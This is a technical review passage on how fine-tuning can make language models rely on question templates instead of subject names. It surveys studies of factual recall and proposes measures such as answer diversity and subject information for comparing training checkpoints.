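A model that has learned to use names can partly lose that ability. After pretraining on general text, developers usually fine-tune a model on a smaller set of examples of the task they want, such as questions with answers. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, found that fine-tuning on true but little-known facts makes a model worse at answering questions about other facts, including ones it stored in pretraining. They attribute this to attention imbalance, in which the model attends so strongly to the template that it makes little use of the subject.

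### When a training example lowers attention to names

Their analysis uses a one-layer transformer with one attention head. A prompt consists of a subject token s and a token p that stands for a question template, such as "What is [X]'s occupation?". As in the linear attention model, the logit of an answer a is the sum of each token's attention k times its score v for that answer:

logit(a) = k(s) v(a, s) + k(p) v(a, p).

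The difference is that k(s) and k(p) must add up to 1. Ghosal and colleagues call v(a, s) the salience of the fact when a is the right answer. They prove that, under certain conditions, salience grows at least in proportion to how often the fact appears in pretraining.

Whether a training example raises or lowers attention to the subject depends on two quantities:

subject relevance = v(a*, s) − Σₐ p̂(a) v(a, s)

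relation relevance = v(a*, p) − Σₐ p̂(a) v(a, p)

Here a* is the right answer and p̂(a) is the probability the model currently assigns to answer a. Each quantity is a token's score for the right answer minus the probability-weighted average of its scores for all answers.

If the relation relevance is larger than the subject relevance, gradient descent raises the template's attention score. All prompts with the same template share that score, so attention to the subject falls in all of them, even for subjects that weren't in the fine-tuning data. If the subject relevance is larger, attention to every subject rises.

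Suppose the only possible answers are "actor" and "politician", and the template adds 1 point to "actor" and nothing to "politician". The model has barely stored the fact that Edwin Wallock was an actor (a salience of 0.2), but it has stored the same fact about Vanessa Angel much better (a salience of 3). It trains on Wallock and then on Angel, with a learning rate of 8, and only attention changes. The last two columns of the table follow a politician with a salience of 1.3 who isn't in the training data. The numbers are invented.

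| | Subject relevance | Relation relevance | Attention to the politician's name | Probability of "politician" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 50% | 54% |
| After Wallock | 0.07 | 0.35 | 36% | 46% |
| After Angel | 0.45 | 0.15 | 50% | 54% |

After the first step, the model answers "actor" for the politician, although its stored knowledge of the politician is unchanged. The second step restores the right answer. With a salience of 3, the answer would have stayed right throughout, which is why attention imbalance does the most harm to little-known facts.

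Fine-tuning on little-known facts lowers attention to subjects mainly when the template already favours their answers. The template here favours "actor", so if Wallock had been a politician, the relation relevance would have been negative and attention to names would have risen.

### Fine-tuning on famous and obscure subjects

Ghosal and colleagues first tested the theory on an artificial language in which some subjects were much more common than others. All the facts used for fine-tuning and testing had appeared in pretraining. Fine-tuning on the most common subjects gave about 10% better accuracy than fine-tuning on the least common. The gap was larger when subject frequencies were more unequal, and it shrank with longer pretraining. The gap appeared even when the model could recall every fact in the pretraining format, so the model had learned the rarer facts too. In a one-layer transformer,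 attention to the template approached 100% during fine-tuning, and accuracy fell steeply.

They then ran a controlled test with PopQA, a set of questions about famous and obscure subjects. For three relations, they took only the questions with the most common answer (USA, soccer or actor) and split them in half by the subject's popularity. They fine-tuned models on each half and tested them on questions with other answers. Accuracy was 44.5% after training on the popular half and 37.4% after training on the obscure half.

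The template alone predicts every training answer in both halves, so training on either one encourages template reliance. But the two halves had the same relations and answers, so the seven-point difference must come from the subjects. Llama-7B also attended less to subjects after training on the obscure half. Training on either half gave similar results on the most popular fifth of the test questions, and the gap grew as the test included more obscure ones, as the theory predicts.

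Ghosal and colleagues tested full datasets by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on either the better-known or the lesser-known half of the training questions. They summarise the drop from using the lesser-known half as 5 to 10%, and list it as 7% on history questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, 6% on PopQA, and 4% on EntityQuestions, a set of short questions based on Wikidata. The MMLU result is the weakest evidence for template reliance, because exam questions don't share a few fixed templates.

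Choosing well-known facts is an easy remedy. Training on the better-known half of the facts matched or beat training on the full set, and on MMLU it raised Llama's accuracy from 58.8% to 61.4%. A random half did only slightly worse than the better-known half, so including some well-known facts may be enough, without removing the obscure ones. This remedy suits developers who want to teach a model to answer questions, but not those who want to teach it new facts.

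### Facts the model has never seen

In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of fine-tuning on entirely new facts. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on biographies of 2,000 invented people, then fine-tuned it on questions about some of them and tested it on the rest. In some runs, all the fine-tuning questions about one attribute, such as a person's university, concerned people the model had never seen. Accuracy on that attribute then fell by more than half for the test group, even though the model had learned their biographies.

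The damage was milder when the questions about that attribute also included known people. As the share of new people grew, accuracy and attention to names both fell.

To test whether the change in attention caused the errors, Dang and colleagues added a penalty that kept the outputs of the attention layers close to their original values. The penalty prevented many of the errors, both on the affected attribute and on real questions from EntityQuestions. But on the real questions, attention to names fell further than it did without the penalty. Changes in attention therefore contribute to the errors, but lower attention to names can't be the whole explanation.

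The errors also spread to tasks with similar wording. After the model trained on new facts in one reasoning task, accuracy fell by 16.6% on tasks with similar wording but a different meaning, and by only 6.7% on tasks with the same meaning but different wording. This fits the theory that training changes the model's attention to the words of the template.

A remedy called KnownPatch puts questions about known people at the end of fine-tuning. When these made up 20% of the training data, accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Shuffling the same questions into the rest of the data helped less. KnownPatch also helped with attributes that the added questions didn't cover, so it does more than refresh particular facts. These tests measure recall of facts the model already had, so they don't show how many of the new facts the model retains after the final stage.

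### Damage from overwriting

Fine-tuning can also damage stored facts. Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their biography model on new invented people, about whom it initially gave confident wrong answers. Within a few hundred steps, its performance on the original people collapsed, and it had learned very little about the new ones. Mixing in biographies of the original people didn't prevent the initial drop, but it helped the model recover.

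This damage seems to come mostly from overwriting rather than template reliance. Attention patterns, including attention to names, remained very stable. Zucchet and colleagues also reproduced the main results with a small MLP that had no attention layers and no template to rely on. It learned 8,192 key-value pairs, then lost many of them when it trained on new pairs.

Fine-tuning on people who had been rare in pretraining caused no such collapse, and accuracy on them rose from about 50% to nearly 70%. This does not contradict the results for little-known facts, because the conditions were different. These biographies used the same kinds of sentences as pretraining, so there was no new question format to learn. No answer was much more common than the others, so there was no strong default to favour.

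In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues found similar damage with real facts. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 questions it could already answer and 8,000 it couldn't. Accuracy on other known facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new ones. They repeated the training while changing only some of the weights.

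| Weights that could change | Accuracy on new facts | Accuracy on other known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| MLP only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| All | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| All, with no new facts in training | | 95.8% |

Changing only the attention weights did very little of the damage, which suggests that attention imbalance was not the main cause here. The known facts in the training data may have kept attention balanced, as Ghosal and colleagues' theory would predict.

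In a second experiment, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model the countries of up to a million invented places. Some had names made from parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Training on a million realistic names lowered accuracy on known facts by 39 points, while training on identifiers never lowered it by more than 4 points. Both sets used the same relation, so template reliance alone would not explain such a large difference.

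The associative-memory account explains this error. If the model's internal representations of Bergadena and Milan overlap, storing "Greece" for Bergadena also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan. The model still uses Milan's name but retrieves the wrong country.

Self-distillation was the most effective remedy for new facts. It penalises the model when its output probabilities move away from those of a copy saved early in fine-tuning. This reduced the loss on known facts from about 15 points to 2, while the model learned nearly as many new facts. On Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, the loss fell from 7.4 points to 1.7. Training only the attention weights protected known facts about equally well but prevented the model from learning new ones.

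### Sentence structure as a clue

A model can also learn to rely on the grammatical structure of a template instead of its meaning. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, give the example of a model that answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" and also to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same sequence of parts of speech.

To study this, they fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on facts from several domains, such as countries and artistic genres. Each domain had its own sentence structure, with deliberately neutral wording. For countries, one template was "[X] is generally understood to have a fundamental association with". The table shows the percentage of correct answers from the instruction-tuned models.

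| Model | Training template | Same structure, opposite meaning | Paraphrase with a new structure | Template from another domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 93 | 90 | 53 | 42 |
| 7B | 92 | 90 | 75 | 51 |
| 13B | 94 | 93 | 84 | 40 |

Reversing the meaning hardly affected accuracy, but changing the structure often lowered it. The drop in the last column is partly expected, because the wording is neutral. Structure was therefore the main clue that a prompt asked for a country, and a template for genres removes that clue. Even a model that interpreted the sentence perfectly would have had little basis for answering with a country.

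These models still use the subject, because the sentence structure can indicate that the answer is a country but not which one. Shaib and colleagues recommend training on more varied sentence structures within each domain, so that no single structure identifies the domain.

### Facts tied to their training wording

The invented capitals that a model could recall only from certain prompts come from a two-stage experiment by Jang and colleagues. In the first stage, one copy of Pythia-410M learned 1,000 capitals only as statements, while another learned them in five forms, including questions and commands. In the second stage, both copies learned 1,000 new capitals from the same set of statements. The table shows how often each copy then gave the right capital for a sample of the new countries.

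| Prompt | First stage with statements only | First stage with five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of [X] is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| - Capital of [X]: | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| The capital of [X]: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| [X]'s capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |
| [X] capital: | 0.0% | 22.7% |
| The city that is the capital of [X] is | 89.5% | 80.1% |

The second stage was the same for both, so the differences must come from the first.

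Jang and colleagues traced the failure on the list-style prompt to what they call the context state, the internal state at the last token before the answer. When they replaced this state in an early layer with the one from the statement prompt, "The capital of [X] is", accuracy on the list-style prompt rose from 0% to 96.3%. The reverse replacement reduced accuracy on the statement prompt from 99.7% to 2.3%.

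The replacement worked almost as well (95.1%) when it came from a statement about a different country. The model still gave the capital of the country in the list-style prompt, so the new state can't have supplied the answer. Instead, it allowed later layers to retrieve the capital using the country's name, which was already in the prompt. The wording therefore determines whether the model uses the country's name to retrieve a capital.

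The last few words matter most. Replacing the colon in the list-style prompt with "is" was enough to raise accuracy to 94.8%.

Training on other prompt forms is an efficient remedy because it carries over to new facts. When 5% of the new facts appeared in all five forms, list-style accuracy on the remaining facts rose to 38.1%, and with 20% it reached 74.4%. Adding only reworded statements for 5% of the facts gave an accuracy of just 0.3%, so the training has to include different kinds of prompt. Earlier training with wrong capitals still raised accuracy to 63.9%, which suggests that the model was learning how to respond to the form rather than the facts themselves.

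The five forms helped little with "[X]'s capital is", and accuracy fell on one longer statement. The need for practice varies, since Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 60.3% of the list-style prompts correctly without it.

### Learning facts and questions together

The timing of the practice matters too. *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* (Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of teaching Llama-3.2-3B about 10,000 invented people. In two-stage training, the model learned all the biographies before practising questions about half of the people. In mixed training, it saw the biographies and questions together. Accuracy on questions about the other half was 35.9% after two-stage training and 74.7% after mixed training. For a Pythia model, the figures were 10.5% and 48.9%.

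An earlier paper with the same title, *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* (2025), also reports a gap of over 38 points. The two are probably versions of the same work, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

Both versions of Llama could complete at least 97% of the biographies, so the two-stage model had stored the facts. Each person had only one biography, and every biography listed the attributes in the same order. The two-stage model did worse on most of the later attributes.

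| Attribute, in order | Two-stage | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 78.9% | 89.0% |
| Birth city | 47.8% | 89.4% |
| University | 21.7% | 79.4% |
| Job | 19.1% | 74.5% |
| Employer | 16.4% | 64.8% |
| Blood type | 31.3% | 51.3% |

A likely reason is that the two-stage model tied the later facts to the whole preceding passage rather than just to the name. Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues found that the model's internal states for the full biography differed considerably from those for the matching question. When they shortened the biography to the one relevant sentence, most of the difference disappeared.

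Mixing formats therefore works well, but part of the gain may depend on the rigid biographies. Several differently worded biographies per person might also have helped the two-stage model. Jang and colleagues' results suggest that practice with questions can also come before the facts. Adding the questions only after the model has learned the facts from a single text works poorly here.

### Co-occurrence and factual association

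A model can answer direct questions about every subject and still be unable to use the facts in other ways. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (Zhang, Li and Wu, 2024) distinguishes learning that words tend to appear together from learning how the things they name are related. Zhang, Li and Wu fine-tuned models on two kinds of text containing invented facts about capitals and the animals that cities are famous for.

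The first kind stated each fact directly, in ten wordings, while the second only implied it. For example, a passage might assign a colour to each of London, Paris and Rome, with green for Paris, and then describe the capital of France as green. The model has to connect the two statements to learn that Paris is the capital. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B.

| Test | Direct statements | Implicit statements |
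|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 100% | 100% |
| Multiple choice | 58.2% | 98.8% |
| Question in reverse | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| Indirect reasoning | 65.0% | 84.0% |
| Question that combines two facts | 38.8% | 92.5% |

After training on direct statements, the model gave a country's capital almost the same probability after "The capital city of [X] is not" as after the same sentence without "not". It had learned to produce the city whenever the country and the word "capital" appeared together. The answer still depends on the country, so this isn't template reliance.

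Implicit statements also helped with real facts recently added to Wikipedia. Accuracy on questions that combine several facts rose from 61.3% to 74.6%, while accuracy on direct questions stayed near 98%. The main drawback is the work of preparing the implicit statements. The researchers used templates to generate them from a list of known facts, but ordinary text would need much more complex rewriting.

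Their other method, which works with ordinary text, is to fine-tune the model, reset the upper two thirds of its layers to their original weights, and train it again. On the same real questions, accuracy rose only to 66.2%. Both methods help a model reason with facts it can already recall. But these experiments don't test whether either method would stop a model from giving a template's usual answers, because direct recall was nearly perfect from the start.

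## Low answer diversity within a template: what it shows and when it misleads

A model that relies on the template tends to repeat the same few answers for different subjects. Anyone with a list of subjects can check for this without access to the model's weights. But repetition doesn't prove template reliance, because many subjects may share the same correct answer. Varied answers don't rule it out either, since a model can produce them without using the subject.

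### Measuring how varied the answers are

Suppose we put N subjects into one template and record one answer for each. If q(a) is the share of those answers that are a, we can measure their diversity by

- the number of distinct answers divided by N,
- the share of the commonest answer, which is the largest q(a), or
- the entropy of the answers, H(q) = −Σ q(a) ln q(a), which is 0 when every answer is the same and ln K when K answers are equally common.

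These figures are hard to interpret until we calculate them for the correct answers too. In the example of 100 birthplaces, the correct answers include only four cities, so even a perfect model has a ratio of distinct answers to prompts of 0.04. Its most common answer has a share of 40%, and its entropy is 1.28 nats. A model that answers London 80 times and Paris 20 times has values of 0.02, 80% and 0.50 nats, so it repeats answers more than a perfect model would.

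Relations differ enormously in how many subjects share an answer. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) uses facts with an average of 189 landmarks per continent, 64 athletes per sport and one country per capital. A perfect model would therefore score about 0.005 on the first measure for continents and almost 1 for capitals. Both calculations must also use the same subjects, because the number of distinct answers grows more slowly than the number of subjects.

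*Static Embeddings as Efficient Knowledge Bases?* (2021) made early use of these measures to compare BERT with fastText, an older method that gives each word a single fixed vector. Relations had 151 possible answers on average, of which BERT gave 85 and fastText gave 119. One answer, often the most common correct one, tended to dominate BERT's predictions for a relation. When the researchers left out the facts with the most common correct answer, BERT's accuracy dropped to 35.7%, while fastText's rose to 42.5%. Leaving out these facts is a useful check on any accuracy score. In the birthplace example, leaving out the 40 Londoners lowers the accuracy of a model that always answers London from 40% to zero, but doesn't change the accuracy of a model that answers every question correctly.

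The wording around the subject can also make answers more varied. *Comparing Template-based and Template-free Language Model Probing* (Shaier, Bennett and colleagues, 2024) tested 16 models of the BERT generation on the same facts in templates and in sentences from Wikipedia. ALBERT-large gave about 60% fewer distinct answers with the templates. But the Wikipedia sentences contain clues besides the name, such as a description of someone as a Chinese singer-songwriter from Shenzhen, so the more varied answers don't show that the model made more use of the name.

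### Subject information

To find out whether the answers depend on the subject, we need the model's probabilities as well as its answers. Let p(a | sᵢ) be the probability of answer a for subject sᵢ, and let p̄(a) be the average of these probabilities over all N subjects. Subject information is the entropy of the average distribution minus the average entropy of the individual ones:

I = H(p̄) − (1/N) Σᵢ H(p(· | sᵢ)).

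The first term is large when the model's probability, pooled across all subjects, is spread over many answers. The second is large when the model is uncertain about the answer for each subject. Their difference measures how much we learn about the model's answer from knowing the subject in the prompt.

Three predictors for the 100 people show how this works:

- If a predictor always gives London a probability of 1, both terms are zero, so subject information is 0.
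- If it gives everyone the usual proportions of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, both terms are 1.28 nats, so subject information is again 0.
- If it gives each person's true birthplace a probability of 1, the average distribution still has an entropy of 1.28 nats, but the individual ones have none. Subject information is 1.28 nats.

The predictor with the usual answer proportions gives varied answers if it samples them and only London if it always picks the most likely one. Changing the decoding method, the rule for turning probabilities into answers, can therefore change diversity without changing subject information.

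The table adds three more predictors. The first guesses the city from the name, in a group where Londoners have French names, Parisians English ones, Romans Spanish ones and people from Madrid Italian ones, so every name is misleading. The second answers Paris for the 30 people with French-looking names in the earlier example and London for everyone else. The third gives London a probability of 100% for Londoners. For people born elsewhere, it gives London 51% and the true city 49%.

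| Predictor | Accuracy | Distinct answers | Share of commonest answer | Entropy of answers | Subject information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always London | 40% | 1 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Samples from the usual proportions | 30% | 4 | about 40% | about 1.28 | 0 |
| Knows every fact | 100% | 4 | 40% | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| Guesses from misleading names | 0% | 4 | 40% | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| Guesses Paris for French names, otherwise London | 58% | 2 | 70% | 0.61 | 0.61 |
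| True city a close second to London | 40% | 1 | 100% | 0 | 0.49 |

The predictor that ranks the true city second always answers London, even though it has stored every birthplace. The stored birthplaces appear only in its probabilities, so counting its answers would miss them, but subtracting the template's preference can recover them.

However, a model's answers can carry information about the subject without the model knowing the facts. The predictor that guesses from misleading names has as much subject information as the one that knows every fact, yet all its answers are wrong. Real names are seldom that misleading and can support good guesses. Inoshita (2026), in *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names*, tested models on names from 99 nationalities, none of which made up much more than 1% of the data. A simple classifier that used only letter patterns chose the right nationality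 for 48% of the names. GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, reached 76%, though it may have recognised some of the people. The classifier's answers are varied, depend on the subject and are right nearly half the time, even though it has no facts about the people in the test.

A model can also use the subject's name but retrieve facts about someone or something else. Rohweder and colleagues tried to read out what OLMo-3-7B associates with each subject. For the actor Rolf Thommessen, the top result was the beginning of "whistleblowing", apparently because a law firm called Thommessen is known for that topic. For the actor Barry Sobel, the results included "Jewish" and "Israel", which fit the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel better. Such errors raise subject information.

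Overconfidence also raises subject information. If the predictor that goes by French names gives calibrated probabilities instead of committing fully to its best guess, its subject information falls from 0.61 to 0.29 nats, while its accuracy stays at 58%. This matters when comparing a model before and after instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that teaches it to follow requests. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba, 2024) found that the tuned version of Llama 2 7B was less accurate than the original (59% against 66%). Its average confidence was 21 points above its accuracy, while the original's was 9 points below. The paper didn't calculate subject information, but such tuning could raise it while making a model worse at recalling facts.

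### Calculating it in practice

A single sampled answer for each subject isn't enough to calculate subject information. If we treat each answer as certain, the entropy for every subject is zero, and the predictor that samples from the usual proportions appears to have about 1.28 nats of subject information instead of none. If the model's probabilities aren't available, we can estimate them by sampling many answers to the same prompt. Zhao and colleagues, for example, drew 100 answers per prompt to estimate a model's confidence.

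The formula comes from *An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels*, where Sorensen, Robinson and colleagues (2022) used it for a different purpose, to choose between templates without knowing the right answers. They wrote 20 templates for each of eight datasets and calculated the mutual information between the inputs and the model's answers. With the largest version of GPT-3, choosing the template with the highest mutual information closed, on average, 90% of the accuracy gap between a typical template and the best one.

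That result supports a link between mutual information and accuracy, but it doesn't show that one can replace the other. The inputs were mostly passages, stories and reviews, which often contain the information needed for the answer. The method also did poorly on two datasets where almost no combination of model and template was clearly better than chance. When a model can't do the task, its answers may depend on the input without being any more accurate.

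### When repetition is a false alarm

Some relations have few possible answers. If a model names the same continent for hundreds of landmarks, it may be right about most of them. Comparing its answers with the correct ones prevents us from mistaking this low diversity for template reliance, but such relations are still poor tests for it, because a default answer and a recalled one are often the same.

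Different answers can also look identical because they begin with the same token. Rohweder and colleagues gave OLMo-3-7B eight examples of people and their universities, followed by a new person's name, and took the model's next token as its answer. For 54 of 91 people, that token was "University". Those answers may have been different universities rather than one strong default, since 29 of the 69 universities in the data have names that start with the word. The model might have gone on to write "University of Oxford" for one person and "University of Tokyo" for another.

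The right baseline for the model's 59% is the share of the 91 people whose university's name begins with "University". Most universities in the data have only one or two people, so that share is probably near 42%, the proportion of universities with such names. Some of the model's answers may therefore be defaults, but we can't tell which ones from the first token.

The same problem affects other relations. Among the correct answers for people's mothers, 61% share a first token with another answer, as do 58% of those for fathers. The birth years and election years of presidents are an extreme case. The model's tokenizer treats the space before a number as a separate token, so every answer began with a bare space, and a diversity measure based on the first token would have recorded the same answer for every president. When Rohweder and colleagues tested how often a linear approximation reproduced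 the model's own answer, both relations at first got a perfect score. After they moved the space into the prompt, the scores fell to 74% and 79%, and the model turned out to predict the years correctly.

The remedy is to let the model finish the name, or to calculate the probability of each complete answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. Treating different answers as one because they share a first token can lower subject information but never raise it, so measuring only first tokens can understate how much the model uses the subject. The effect isn't always large. When Sorensen and colleagues rescored a set of stories using complete words, accuracy fell by only 0.03 on average.

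Chat formats are another cause of repetition. Developers usually train chat models on conversations with special markers that show who is speaking. Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, gave five chat models the same instructions with and without the full format. The plain instruction produced more varied outputs in 41 of 45 combinations of model and task. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct was asked to name books, for example, the entropy of the titles was 4.03 with the plain instruction and 1.49 with the full format. Replacing the markers with meaningless ones, or with the plain words "user" and "assistant", restored only part of the variety.

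The study shows that a difference in diversity between a base model and its chat version may come from the chat format, so a fair comparison needs the same prompt format and decoding method for both. It doesn't show that a chat format makes a model ignore the subject of a factual prompt, because it used creative and open-ended tasks with many acceptable outputs and compared repeated answers to the same request.

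If the subjects, prompt and scoring stay fixed, a small set of possible answers or a shared first token can't by itself explain a change in answer diversity between checkpoints.

### Removing the subjects from the training text

Removing a subject from the training text instead of the prompt can show how well a model does without having read about that subject. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (Oji, Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to test whether facts learned in English become available in Persian. The model is an English one with 572 million parameters, trained further on Persian. The test covers 500 facts from 20 relations, and the model chooses between the right answer and four wrong ones.

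The wrong answers come in two sets. The close ones are chosen to be plausible, such as other Iranian cities for an Iranian poet. The random ones are correct answers to other questions about the same relation. The table gives accuracy in Persian for different versions of the Persian training text.

| Persian training text | Close wrong answers | Random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 31.4% |
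| Complete | 46.6% | 61.6% |
| Without sentences that mention both subject and answer | 40.0% | 54.2% |
| Without any sentence that mentions the subject | 32.4% | 42.4% |
| With neutral sentences in place of those about the subject | 28.0% | 35.2% |
| Without a similar amount of unrelated text | 47.2% | 61.4% |

Removing every mention of the subjects lowered accuracy against the close wrong answers by 14 points, while removing unrelated text didn't lower it at all, so the drop came from the missing facts. Removing only the sentences that paired subject and answer left much of the accuracy intact, probably because the model had put the facts together from neighbouring sentences. Ensuring that a model couldn't have learned a fact therefore requires removing much more than the sentences that state it.

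The close wrong answers lowered accuracy more on some relations than on others. Accuracy fell from 92% to 52% on continents and from 96% to 48% on which country a city is the capital of. On relations such as occupation and languages spoken, it fell only 4 to 20 points, to between 40% and 48%. Oji and colleagues suggest that having few possible answers may explain part of the remaining accuracy on relations such as religion, which has eight in their data.

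That is plausible, but accuracy on continent questions fell 40 points even though they have only six possible answers. The remaining accuracy could also come from what the model learned in English, since the original model answered at least 92% of the English questions about continents correctly. The study does show that a model can answer questions about subjects it has never read about in Persian with accuracy well above the 26% scored by a model with no Persian training. For such relations, correct answers are weak evidence of recall, just as repeated answers are weak evidence that the model relies on the template.

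The close wrong answers also show when the model is guessing from names. After all mentions of the Persian subjects were removed, the model was tested on facts about them that it had known in English. It chose correctly in 55% of cases when the wrong answers were random and in 25% when they were close. A Persian name helps the model pick an Iranian city from a random list, but not from a list of Iranian cities. The 25% is based on only about 24 facts, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

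Multiple-choice scoring is unsuitable for measuring diversity when each fact has its own five options. A model that always picks the most common city listed could choose Tehran for one person and Paris for another without using either person's name. To compare diversity, every subject needs the same list of options, or the model must answer without a list.

### Tests that confirm template reliance

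When a model repeats itself and none of these false alarms applies, changing the prompt can help identify the cause. The table gives the typical result of each test for each source of answers.

| Change to the prompt | Answer from the template | Guess from the name | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap in another real subject | Little change | Follows the look of the new name | Follows the facts about the new subject |
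| Mask the subject | Little change | Returns to the template's usual answers | Returns to the template's usual answers |
| Use an invented name | Little change | Still follows the look of the name | No fact to recall |
| Rephrase the template | May change to another default for everyone | Often stays the same | Often stays the same |

Swapping subjects in the template works best when their correct answers differ from each other and from the suspected default. Comparing the probabilities as well as the top answers helps identify a model that always ranks a default such as London just above the correct city.

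Cao and colleagues masked the subject to get the template-only distribution, which they compared with BERT's ordinary predictions. Zhao and colleagues summarise how uneven such a distribution is with a bias level of 1 − H/H_max, where H_max is the entropy when all candidate answers are equally likely. They replace the subject with "N/A", a question mark or nothing, and average the results. A bias level of 1 means that a single answer gets all the probability. But the predictor with the usual proportions for the four cities has a bias level of only 0.08, although it never uses the subject. Measuring how far a model depends on the template-only distribution therefore requires comparing that distribution with the model's unmasked predictions.

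Masking the subject can also change the kind of answer a prompt elicits. Saynova and colleagues found that GPT-2 XL connected an invented band, Oasis of Prejudice, with London. Their template filter missed this because it replaced the band's name with "It", and the model mostly completed "It was founded in" with years. A placeholder such as "The band" might have elicited places instead.

Invented names rule out recall, provided they really are invented. Saynova and colleagues took names from an online generator, including 1,000 fantasy names and 200 each in German, Korean, Russian, French and Japanese styles, and checked them against Wikidata. The check finds only exact matches, so it could miss a slightly different spelling of a real person's name.

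Even an invented name can hint at an answer. In 1,771 cases, GPT-2 XL gave a stable answer about an invented subject although no filter had detected a shortcut. It associated "Nina Schopenhauer" with philosophy and "Roch Chagnon" with anthropology, probably because of the philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer and the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon. Varied answers to invented names therefore show how much a model can infer from names alone. For a fair comparison with real people, the invented names should come from the same mix of languages as the real ones.

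Rephrasing a prompt shows whether a default answer depends on one wording. Zhao and colleagues wrote and generated 100 templates for each of 41 relations. When the subject was meaningless, "science" had an average probability of 8% across the "instance of" templates, but 53% with "[Y] contains [X] as one of its elements", where [Y] is the answer. They also measured consistency, the share of pairs of prompts for the same fact that give the same answer. If three of four prompts give Rome and one gives London, three of the six pairs agree, so consistency is 50%.

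Llama 3 8B's consistency was 2% with just an instruction and 40% when the prompt included four examples in the same template. The 2% is partly due to the form of its answers, because only 16% of them were single words when the prompt had no examples. Disagreement between wordings is therefore weak evidence that the model's default answer changes, unless its answers have a comparable form.

Using many templates can also overstate what a model knows if a fact counts as known whenever any wording produces the right answer. By that standard, Llama 3 8B's accuracy without examples in the prompt rose from an average of 34% to 88%, which Zhao and colleagues treat as an approximate upper limit on what the model has stored. Some of the gain could come from template reliance. If four templates default to London, Paris, Rome and Madrid, a model that ignores the subject gets all of the 100 birthplaces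 right at least once. Requiring the same answer from several wordings, as Saynova and colleagues do, avoids this error but excludes facts that the model can retrieve from only one kind of prompt.

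## Comparing checkpoints to detect template reliance

Suppose two checkpoints from the same training run each get 40 of the 100 birthplaces right. The first answers London for everyone, while the second confidently answers each of the four cities for 25 people. Accuracy doesn't distinguish them, but subject information is 0 for the first and ln 4, or 1.39 nats, for the second.

Even with better measures, a single checkpoint doesn't show how the model changed during training. If subject information is 0.3 nats, the model could be starting to use names or losing that ability. If it answers London for someone born in Rome, it may never have learned the fact. But if an earlier checkpoint answered Rome for that person across several wordings of the prompt, the model had probably learned the fact, and later training either erased it or stopped the model from using it.

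### What to measure at each checkpoint

No published study appears to combine measures of answer diversity with a comparison of checkpoints. The following procedure combines methods that researchers have used separately.

1. Choose a list of subjects with varied correct answers, a few templates, a prompt format and a decoding method. Use them unchanged at every checkpoint.
2. For each subject, record the probability of every candidate answer, written out in full. Calculate accuracy, answer diversity and subject information.
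3. Mask the subject to get that checkpoint's template-only distribution, and measure how far the ordinary predictions are from it.
4. Repeat with a second list of subjects whose correct answers have a different mix, such as 100 people of whom 40 were born in Madrid and 10 in London.
5. Choose checkpoints just before and after any large change and examine their internal states.

The template-only distribution needs recalculating each time because the default answer can change during training. A natural measure of distance for step 3 is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the prediction for each subject, p(· | sᵢ), and the template-only distribution t. It splits exactly into two parts:

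(1/N) Σᵢ KL(p(· | sᵢ) ‖ t) = I + KL(p̄ ‖ t).

Here I is subject information and p̄ is the model's average prediction. The last term measures how far masking the subject shifts that average.

Suppose t gives London 40% and the other three cities 30%, 20% and 10%. For the checkpoint that gives each city to 25 people, the distance is 1.51 nats, of which 1.39 is subject information. For the checkpoint that is certain of London for everyone, the distance is 0.92 nats, and none of it is subject information. A reader who looked only at the total distance could therefore conclude that the second checkpoint uses names, when masking has only made it less certain of London.

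### Telling lost facts from unused ones

The table shows what to expect when reliance fades, when it returns, and when a model forgets facts by mixing people up.

| | Reliance fades | Reliance returns | The model mixes people up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Rises from the default answer's share | Falls back towards that share | Falls, possibly below that share |
| Answer diversity | Rises towards that of the correct answers | Falls | Changes little |
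| Subject information | Rises | Falls | Stays high |
| Distance from the template-only distribution | Grows | Shrinks | Stays large |
| Answers for the second list | Start to follow the new people | Have the same mix as for the first list | Vary between people but are often wrong |

Leaving out the people whose correct answer is the default makes these changes in accuracy easier to see.

A model that has lost a fact may fall back on the template's usual answer, just like one that still stores the fact but no longer uses it. Testing other wordings can help distinguish the two, because reliance may affect only one template, while no wording can bring back a fact the model has lost.

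Behnia and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on data in which each fact appeared in most of the templates, and it recalled the facts perfectly. They then trained it on data in which each fact appeared in very few templates, and its accuracy fell on every measure. The model may have overwritten the facts, or it may have begun to use the template to predict the answer. We can't tell which from accuracy alone, but measuring subject information throughout the second stage would help.

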